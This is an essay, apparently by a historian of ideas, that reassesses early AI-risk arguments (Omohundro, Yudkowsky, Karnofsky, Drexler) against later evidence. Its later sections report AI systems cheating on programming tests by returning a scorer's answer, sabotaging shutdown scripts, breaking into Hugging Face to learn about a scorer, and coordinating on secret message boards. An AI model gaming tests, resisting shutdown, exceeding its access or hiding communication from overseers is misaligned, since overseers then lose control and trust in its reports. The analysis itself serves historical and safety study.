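Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove part of Omohundro's argument. They divided an imaginary universe into regions and asked what an agent would do in a region it didn't care about. If the agent can spend one unit of spare energy there on a solar panel that returns three units, it loses nothing by building the panel and can use the gain elsewhere. It will therefore leave the region alone only if its utility function gives it a reason to. They admitted that anyone who found Omohundro's claims obvious would find their theorems trivial. The proof covers the last step of his argument and assumes the fourth, since their agent has a utility function from the start.

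In 2016 Omohundro himself reduced the argument to one sentence: if you want to play good chess and can't play once you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He left out self-rewriting and the theorem about utility.

Later systems make it easier to see how much depended on the missing steps. The language models behind today's agents generally don't rewrite themselves as they work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not first have to make themselves consistent utility maximisers. So a machine can do some of what Omohundro described without steps two to five. But he needed those steps to claim that his argument covered AI systems "of any design", because they explain why machines that start out different would end up alike. Without them, the argument applies only to a machine that already pursues a goal fairly consistently.

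The short version is also ambiguous. It concludes that a chess robot "should" protect itself, while in Memphis Omohundro said that it would. He could treat these as the same because he had defined an intelligent system as one that does whatever best serves its goal. What a language model does can differ from what would best serve its goal. It may fail to protect itself even when protecting itself would help with its task, or it may resist being turned off because people often do so in the stories it learned from.

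Historians who call such resistance a basic AI drive attribute it to a cause it may not have. If it is a habit learned from stories or from rewards for finishing tasks, a developer might remove it by changing the training. Omohundro expected a powerful machine to treat that kind of correction as another obstacle.

### "Alignment", "reward hacking" and "training"

Hull would allow all three modern words if the historian explained how their meanings had changed. Jardine would also ask whether the things each word presupposes existed at the time.

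"Alignment", in the broad sense of making an AI's goals agree with human interests, fits everything from *Creating Friendly AI* onwards. Yudkowsky called this "Friendly AI" in 2001 and still used that term in 2006, when he asked for comments on his chapter. By 2016 Benson-Tilsen and Soares were writing of goals "not completely aligned with human values", so the word is not anachronistic for their paper. But AI companies now also use "alignment" for adjusting a finished language model so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, and nobody had such a model to adjust in 2001. A historian who writes that Yudkowsky worked on alignment should add that he was trying to specify the goals of a machine nobody had yet built.

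"Reward hacking" presupposes a reward that can differ from what the designer wants. Hibbard's design had such a reward, so the term passes Jardine's test when applied to the smiley faces, even though it became common only after Amodei's group used it in 2016. A historian who uses it should explain that the machine exploits a recogniser's mistake, and only after becoming powerful. The term fits the permanent smiles less well, because in that case the designer has chosen the wrong thing to reward.

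"Training" needs the most care of these words, although it looks the least likely to mislead. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of training a network on photographs, he meant what researchers mean now. Hibbard never used the word in his 2001 column, where machines "learn" and people "hard-wire" the result. He also used reinforcement learning to mean more than a way of preparing a product. His 2002 paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* treats it as a theory of the mind, in which consciousness helps a brain connect its actions with much later rewards. A historian can say that Hibbard proposed to train machines on expressions of happiness, but should add that he expected the learning to continue for as long as the machines ran.

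Hibbard later made a similar slip about his own writing. In 2006 he recalled using the phrase "supervised learning" in the 2001 paper to mean reinforcement by outside trainers, but the phrase doesn't appear in the column on his website.

Kanal, whose system may be the source of the tank story, wrote in 1991 that his group had set the weights by statistical methods "rather than iterative training procedures". Saying that they trained a network would contradict him. It would be just as wrong to say that Omohundro's robot acquires its drives in training. In Omohundro's account, the robot changes itself and would develop the same drives whatever method its builders had used.

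## How verdicts on early AI-risk writing changed from 2016 to 2026

A historian who has described Omohundro's robot accurately may still want to judge how good the argument was. Anyone judging it today knows about the break-in at Hugging Face, and psychologists have tested how well people can set aside their knowledge of later events.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One was the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They read that the Gurkhas were few but brave, and that the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

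One group of students heard nothing about how the war ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. The average estimates among English-speaking students were:

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
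| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't been told any outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their beliefs also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated the relevance of the officers' caution at 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

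In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This task is closest to what historians do when they ask how convincing Omohundro should have seemed to his audience in Memphis.

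Fischhoff noted that raising an estimate after the event isn't always a mistake. A judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars can reasonably raise their chances from 50 to 60 per cent if they win the fifth. Likewise, we can learn something about how AI agents behave from the events of 2026, but those events add nothing to the evidence that people had in 2008.

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Chen and colleagues found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations, among 890 people in 2021. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no difference among 431 Brazilians in their planned analysis, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The catalogue lists another failed replication, but describes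 it in almost the same words as Seda's, so the two may be the same study.

These failures cast more doubt on how strong the bias is in Fischhoff's written exercises than on whether it exists. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many other experiments and in real life, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Historians therefore can't avoid it by resolving to be careful. Fischhoff thought helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work better.

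Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, recommended "considering the opposite", which means imagining how things could have happened differently and what would have caused that. A historian could imagine a 2026 in which AI agents had stayed inside their test environments, and ask which of Omohundro's critics would then look prophetic. Roese and Vohs also found that expertise protects people only in fields where they get clear and frequent feedback, and experts on superintelligence have had hardly any. Meuer (2022) reports that hindsight bias also occurs in written work such as Wikipedia articles, so a historian can't rely on summaries written after the event either.

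### Four kinds of verdict

People who say that an early writer "was right" may mean that the claim was true, that the writer had good grounds for it at the time, that it came true for the reason the writer gave, or that it influenced what happened. A writer can be right in one of these senses but not another. John Perry was right about Kelvin's mistake and had good grounds, but few people listened. Democritus was right about atoms, but apparently without any evidence.

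Hindsight bias is most dangerous when a historian judges whether someone had good grounds for a claim, because the historian must disregard how things turned out.

### Muehlhauser on the old forecasts, 2016

Luke Muehlhauser compiled the timeline of AI-risk arguments in 2012. By 2016 he was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wanted to know whether AI's past failures were a reason to discount new forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed predictions of when such AI would arrive, not arguments that it would be dangerous. He traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources.

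He found that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers had exaggerated it. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted that machines would soon be able to do any human work, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a survey of 67 computer scientists published in 1973, 42 per cent of those who answered thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away.

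Muehlhauser also asked which of the sceptics he would have believed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report arguing that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he decided Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found the report persuasive in the 1960s, but admitted he could never read it "without the benefit of knowing how the next 50 years of AI played out".

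Dreyfus's reputation may change again. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", and Muehlhauser had to look elsewhere in Dreyfus's report to see that this meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. In 2016 this was a minor wording problem. Language models now run on digital computers and do much of what those methods failed to do, such as translate well. Dreyfus was wrong if he meant what he literally wrote, but the narrower claim that Muehlhauser found still looks good.

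Muehlhauser had doubts about the evidence too. About 70 per cent of the forecasts in the collection he used came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had compiled the collection, and he suspected that people with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

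### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record, 2022

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. That June, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had long thought about the subject. Garfinkel took the danger seriously himself, but he worried that newcomers were deferring to one famous person and frightening themselves more than the arguments justified.

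Some of his examples are easy to judge because the forecast dates passed without the predictions coming true, and later events can't change that. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, to help with the work.

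Other examples depend on arguments that people still dispute. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky relied heavily on the theorem about consistent choices that Omohundro had also used. Garfinkel agreed with critics such as Rohin Shah, who thought the theorem implied little or nothing about how future AI would behave. But he told readers to count this against Yudkowsky only if they accepted the criticism.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions for his list, and said that a fuller review would surely make a better impression. He also acknowledged that he had not read some of the works he discussed, and thought there was roughly an even chance that he would later want to correct something. In a later comment, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

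Readers can't tell from a list of someone's failed predictions how often that person was right, and a vindication narrative has the same defect because it lists only the successes. To make a fair record, a historian would have to decide which kinds of prediction to count, collect all of them, and only then check how they turned out.

Even a fair record would be evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, not about any particular argument. His mistake about nanotechnology is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it doesn't affect his reasoning about Hibbard's smiley faces, which readers can examine for themselves.

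### Barnett on language models and human values, 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 counted against a claim Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had made for years at MIRI.

They had written a great deal about what Barnett called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. A genie could grant this wish and still leave her dead or badly burned, because the wish omits nearly everything the person cares about. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted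 broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

Barnett thought GPT-4 made this problem look easier than MIRI had suggested. People could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a reasonable answer, and he expected later models to judge about as reliably as an ordinary person. Developers could then use a model's answers as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he warned readers that he was not saying MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand them.

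Barnett summarized MIRI's reply as saying that its argument had always been about getting an AI to care about human values, since a clever enough machine would understand them anyway. He quoted Soares, who had written that most of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Barnett answered that MIRI had described both tasks as hard. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also pointed out that the genie in Bensinger's essay "The genie knows but doesn't care" does care about the function its programmers wrote and ignores only what they meant by it, so writing the right function was part of the problem.

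Barnett's quotations support him on what MIRI people said. They also show that MIRI warned in its 2017 research agenda that a system able to work out its operators' goals would still need to be built to pursue them. A historian therefore can't say that MIRI worried only about writing down values, or that it never worried about writing them down.

The quotations also suggest why GPT-4 came as a surprise. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to an online comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett guessed that people at MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they became superintelligent, which would be too late to help. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. If Barnett's guess is right, part of their pessimism about values depended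 on a mistaken forecast about which abilities would come first.

### Apologies and a complaint, 2026

By 2026 some former sceptics were apologising. In 2015, when many effective altruists were discussing AI catastrophe, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to one of their conferences and did not take the idea seriously. According to henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), Matthews later said that he had been wrong and had dismissed the idea because it was weird.

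Matthews had a good reason to change his mind, since weirdness is weak evidence against an idea. But if people now trust the next weird idea from the same circle, they should also count the ones that failed, such as the prediction that nanotechnology would destroy the world by 2010. The people who worried about AI were right that it would become powerful and important, which many people doubted in 2015. They also expected it to threaten human survival, but more powerful AI doesn't by itself show that they were right about that.

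In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj accepted that the worriers had been right but complained that they had helped to build what they feared. He credited Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei with co-inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that produced the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into useful products. People from the same movement worked out early that models would improve predictably as they grew, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pushed for this at OpenAI and later left to found the AI company Anthropic.

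henryaj compared them unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept his ideas about nuclear chain reactions secret, but conceded that all this might have happened without them. To settle the question, a historian would have to find out what other companies were planning at the time. Google's researchers had designed the transformer and had plenty of computers, so the worriers may have changed when large language models arrived more than whether they did. If the complaint is right, early AI-risk writing was very influential, though not in the way its authors hoped, and this still wouldn't show that its arguments were sound.

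### Rapid self-improvement

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. As Garfinkel describes it, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find a few deep insights and write a program that could improve its own code, and the program would soon become powerful enough to take over the world. When Hanson asked how big a jump he meant, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in little more than a week.

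Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what he called "content", meaning the accumulated knowledge a system needs. Hanson's view looks better today, because developers train language models with enormous amounts of text and computing power. But Garfinkel noted that Hanson wasn't imagining anything like deep learning either.

Yudkowsky thought a small program might be enough because a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte and because he thought a small change in design separated human brains from those of chimpanzees. Garfinkel found these reasons much too weak for such an extreme forecast. They do support part of Yudkowsky's view, since the program that trains a language model can also be quite short. But running that short program takes vast computing power. Anyone could have made this objection in 2008, because evolution needed billions of years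 of trial and error to produce the human genome.

The part of the forecast about machines doing AI research has held up better. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

Doing a large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean speeding it up much. If the 26 per cent referred to working time and the models did their share instantly, the rest would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The models could speed it up further only by helping people with the other 74 per cent.

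For an intelligence explosion, the improvements would also have to keep themselves going. Suppose that an improvement of size 1 speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of size r, which then produces one of size r², and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

and the process dies out. If r is 1 or more, every improvement is at least as large as the one before it, and the process continues until something else stops it. Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

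The central claim of early AI-risk writing can't yet be judged. The claim that little computing power would be needed has held up poorly so far, and predictions of specific dates have held up worst. Muehlhauser found that I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1970 moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

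### Specifying human values

Tests of newer models have partly supported both Barnett and the people he criticised. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on several programming tasks. On one task, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

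Unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, the model classified its own behaviour correctly, and anyone could read its judgement. Barnett would have predicted both. But the model had cheated anyway, which is roughly what MIRI's defenders meant when they said that knowing and caring are different.

A model's judgements might also be good enough for ordinary requests but unsafe for a powerful system to rely on. Suppose a model badly overrates one outcome in a million. A person choosing among ten options will almost never encounter one of these mistakes. A system that searches a billion options will find about a thousand of them, and may choose one because the model rates it so highly. Barnett knew of this kind of objection, but he thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He also thought the demand inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building,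 where the aim was to capture a person's judgements.

Barnett is right about that essay. Whether human-level judgement would be safe in a much more powerful system is a separate question, and no existing model is powerful enough to settle it.

### Self-preservation and resources

In 2025, Palisade Research gave several language models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

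The sabotage looks like the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, but the models may only have put the instruction to finish the problems ahead of the warning. Two researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by telling models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, and the sabotage stopped. Palisade later tested more models and found some that sabotaged the shutdown even when the instructions clearly told them not to. Both results can be correct because the tests used different models and wording.

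The Hugging Face case is better evidence about breaking into computers than about self-preservation or gathering resources. According to METR's report of August 2026, the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn about the scorer. Breaking in as a means to another end fits Omohundro's reasoning, but the agents don't seem to have done it to keep themselves running or to collect computers for later use.

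Evidence can fit a claim well and still do little to support it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the summer a reader gave a 10 per cent chance to Omohundro's general claim, that powerful AI systems of almost any design will protect themselves and seize resources. If the claim is right, the reader thinks there was a 0.9 probability of seeing a break-in of this kind by 2026. But someone who rejects the claim might also expect one, because developers reward agents for high scores and test them on hacking. Suppose the probability in that case was 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the claim is

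(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.14

The reader should raise the probability of the claim only from 10 to about 14 per cent. It would rise to 50 per cent if the break-in had only a 0.1 probability when the claim is false. A second break-in with the same probabilities as in the main example would raise it from 14 to 20 per cent, but only if the two break-ins were independent, and incidents involving similar models trained in similar ways are not independent.

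Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the break-in was if Omohundro was wrong. This is hard to estimate in hindsight, because once people see the break-in as what he predicted, they may stop looking for other reasons to expect it. The same reasoning applies to evidence against him. GPT-4's good behaviour in 2023 did little to refute Omohundro, because he was writing about much more powerful systems and would not have expected GPT-4 to seize anything.

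### How the verdicts compare

As of October 2026, the evidence supports roughly these answers:

| | Rapid self-improvement | Specifying human values | Self-preservation and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | AI helps to build AI, but no runaway growth yet | Models judge ordinary cases well but don't always act on it | Some models resist shutdown in tests; little sign of hoarding resources |
| Good grounds at the time? | Weak for such a confident forecast | Fairly good, given how badly computers handled language | Good for a warning, weak for "any design" |
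| Right for the stated reason? | Mostly not, since progress took vast computing power | Partly | Uncertain, because models may copy people or misread instructions |
| Influential? | Probably, on people who founded or joined AI companies | Yes, on research into human feedback | Yes, on which tests researchers run |

Verdicts about influence are the least certain because they depend on what a small circle of people read and discussed, which few historians have traced in detail. Influence can also confuse the other verdicts. If some models resist shutdown partly because they learned from old stories and essays about machines that refuse to be switched off, the early writers helped produce the evidence that now seems to prove them right.

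### Why the verdicts reversed

Between 2015 and 2026, readers went from calling early AI-risk writing fanciful to calling it partly refuted and then prophetic, though they didn't all agree at any given time. Some of this change came from new evidence. GPT-4 showed that machines could understand language long before they could outthink people at everything, and that conclusion still stands.

Other apparent reversals happened because people were looking at different claims. GPT-4 was evidence about whether a machine can tell good outcomes from bad ones, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was evidence about what machines do in pursuit of a high score. The break-in didn't refute Barnett's argument, because he never claimed that a machine with good judgement would behave well. It seems to refute him only if a reader treats each event as a verdict on early AI-risk writing as a whole.

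Present knowledge is therefore a limited standard. Historians can use it to settle forecasts that had a date, such as nanotechnology by 2010, and to show what particular models did in particular tests. They can't yet use it to settle claims about "sufficiently powerful" systems, and a historian who treats the latest model as the final evidence will have to keep revising the book. Garfinkel reported in 2022 that many researchers no longer found sudden take-off convincing. A historian who had used that opinion to dismiss the 2008 debate would have had to reopen it in 2026, when AI companies began reporting how much of their own research AI was leading.

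## Early AI-safety proposals that were dropped and later taken up again

New AI systems have changed opinions of early safety proposals as well as early warnings. Some proposals that seemed mistaken or hopeless in the 2010s looked promising again once language models arrived. To show that people gave one of them up too soon, a historian has to establish the same things as for phlogiston: that somebody held that version of the idea, that work on it really stopped, that stopping was a poor decision given the evidence of the time, and that continuing could plausibly have led to a gain worth the resources required.

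### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people kept asking him about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). One of his objections was that the institute assumed any powerful AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. He thought it could be a tool instead, like Google Maps.

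In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they could leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky expected such a system to make mistakes, but he saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

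He also noticed that Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. A tool doesn't fit this definition, so it is not a counterexample to Omohundro's argument. The claim to cover systems "of any design" applies only to systems that pursue goals in this way.

The idea was about a year old by then. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute.

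Muehlhauser, the institute's head, told Karnofsky that he was wrong about tools but that the institute had never answered the point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote an answer, in which he said he thought the instruction to report the best action hid most of the difficulty. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the tool or ask for an explanation they can follow. The tool must then choose an explanation by predicting how people will react to each one. If the programmers have told it to favour whatever leads to a good result, a false explanation may score highest.

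This reply is strong when the advice is too complicated to check, but it hardly applies to route planners. Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about friendly AI, so it would be better to find ways of stopping people from launching unsafe agents.

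By 2016 Karnofsky had largely given up the argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might be why experts weren't worried about AI. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, describes how, after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, AI researchers seemed mostly uninterested in the risks, without any particular reason to dismiss them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no researcher criticise it with an argument like his.

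That is good evidence against Karnofsky's explanation of the experts' silence, but weak evidence against the distinction, which could be sound even if no researcher had thought of it. His other reasons were better. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep networks also made it hard to see how a system had reached its answer, whereas his tool was supposed to show its reasoning. He still thought tools had some potential.

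In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote text that people could use or discard. It looked a lot like a tool, but the resemblance doesn't show that its developers got the idea from Karnofsky. ChatGPT also works differently from his tool, which scores possible actions and displays the scores. A chat model produces words, and its explanation of an answer may not describe how it arrived at that answer.

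Developers soon turned the same models into agents. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculation from action, but this also makes it easy to add the action back. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* had argued that developers would want to do so because agents are more useful.

A historian writing in early 2023 might have said that Karnofsky gave up on tool AI too soon. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the same historian might have praised his foresight, even though the reasons Karnofsky gave in 2016 were just as good in early 2023.

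### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford best known for his writing on nanotechnology, made a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single rational mind pursuing a goal. He thought it could instead be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task. One service would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself.

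Limited tasks also weaken the argument that machines will seize resources. A system that has an hour and a fixed budget to translate a document gains nothing from a power station it could use next year. Drexler did not think this made the world safe, because people could use the same services to build dangerous agents.

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Within four years a single model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Drexler had imagined separate systems for these jobs, so his picture seemed out of date.

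Drexler reviewed his 2019 report section by section in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He thought that its general model still fitted "quite well", although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He admitted that language models weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build, because such agents now seemed easier to make than he had thought. He expected people to make them even though he knew of no persuasive argument for doing so. He also thought language models had borne out his 2019 claim that machine learning could produce models of what people approve of. Barnett made a similar point about GPT-4 later that year.

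Drexler offered his picture both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice on how to develop it. Language models count against the description if it means many different systems. There are millions of AIs today if every running copy of a model counts as one, but far fewer if copies of the same model count only once. The advice could still be good even if nobody follows it.

Part of Drexler's advice looks harder to follow since the summer of 2026. He thought designers could prevent AI systems from conspiring by giving them different knowledge and roles, making them compete, and keeping them from remembering earlier dealings. In 2023 he added that communication between models was "strictly optional". Yet OpenAI's agents reportedly coordinated on secret message boards before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that models may communicate when nobody has arranged it, though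 it doesn't refute Drexler's scheme, which calls for rival systems that look for flaws in one another's proposals.

Drexler's proposal barely counts as dropped, because he kept developing it himself under the name "open agencies". His later version therefore clearly descends from the earlier one. Companies that now combine several models in one product are doing something similar, but only evidence about what their engineers read could show that they got the idea from him.

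### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) was a proposal about what a superintelligence should do if somebody could make it reliably pursue a chosen goal. Yudkowsky introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey him but not help him. Yudkowsky said that Fred's "volition" was for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

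A superintelligence would do this for everyone and on every subject, working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, which is why Yudkowsky called them coherent. A strong and settled preference in 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60 per cent, so he didn't mean a majority vote. Preventing something would require less agreement than making it happen.

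Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him the diamond was in it, so the distance is short. At a long distance, he could not understand his extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky wanted such wishes to have some power to stop things but very little to start them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

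Yudkowsky noted that his text had gone out of date within two days, though he thought it was still roughly right. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he soon considered it obsolete because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. It also lists two more lasting problems: people's values might not converge, and nobody knew how to write the program. Yudkowsky had said that ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Others continued to discuss the idea, and Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presented it as an alternative to programming a single moral theory into a machine.

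Language models made it possible to try a small part of the idea, because they can predict what people would say. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published a proposal in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". He suggested that small groups of people discuss questions of value with help from AI. Developers would then train a language model on records of these discussions, so that it could simulate similar discussions of new questions. His examples included what a chatbot should say when someone asks about abortion and, in future, which drugs are safe to approve. Leike (2023) stressed that this was an idea he wanted to discuss and did not necessarily represent his company's views.

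Leike's subtitle is good evidence that his proposal descends from the earlier one, but other proposals may only look related. *Alignment*, a post that suggested telling an AI to "do what I would have wanted you to do", drew a comment congratulating its author on reinventing a one-person version of Yudkowsky's idea from scratch.

The discussion of that post also covered a limit on using language models for this purpose. Nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one on the internet is wrong or fictional, and a program that predicts text well will produce another convincing fake. Likewise, no text records what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Researchers could test Leike's version by comparing the simulated discussion with one that real people hold afterwards. They have no such test for the wishes people would form only after much longer reflection,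 which were the ones that worried Yudkowsky most.

When people abandoned this idea in 2004, they had no way to build even the modest version without language models, so they did not give up on it too soon.

### Choosing what to recover

Chang's argument about phlogiston reached readers interested in AI through a LessWrong essay that blamed Lavoisier's followers for delaying chemistry by decades. The essay argues that innovators should find out what an old theory did better and build that into the new one. It doesn't discuss AI.

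Two of the chemists it quotes unintentionally support Gordin's objection that present science decides which old ideas look valuable. In 1871, when the conservation of energy was a recent discovery, William Odling wrote that the phlogiston chemists had grasped what people now called potential energy. In 1926, when electrons were still fairly new, Gilbert Lewis wrote that the same chemists had been nearly right about electrons.

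Judgments of the AI proposals have also changed with the technology. Tool AI looked better while the best-known systems were chatbots and worse once companies were selling agents. Extrapolated volition became more interesting when machines could predict people's opinions. To test whether historians can do more than follow the latest systems, we need a proposal that language models don't make more appealing.

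In his 2004 text, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI that rewrites its own code should prove that it will keep the same goal through every change. If the first version has the right goal, and each version installs a successor only after proving that the successor has that goal too, then every later version will have it. Yudkowsky called this "relatively straightforward" in theory, but it conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which implies that a consistent system of ordinary mathematics can't prove that whatever it proves is true. A program that reasons in such a system therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor will act only on what it has proved. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found only partial ways around it.

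Their institute, MIRI, continued with related mathematics. *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016) announced logical induction, a theory that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It also said that half of the research team had started on a separate machine learning agenda. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explained that they did so because future AI might have a lot in common with the machine learning of the time.

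This was a forecast about which machines would matter, and so far it has been right. If a language model has goals, they are somewhere in its billions of weights, and nobody can state them precisely enough to prove that a successor shares them. An older objection came from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter whom Karnofsky quoted in 2012. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe and then find that the proof was wrong or had used the wrong definition of safety. He said that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of practice.

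A historian could still recover the theorems, which are true whatever machines people build. Anyone can check them, as they can Chang's experiments on boiling water. But the fact that the theorems are true doesn't show that they would make an AI safer.

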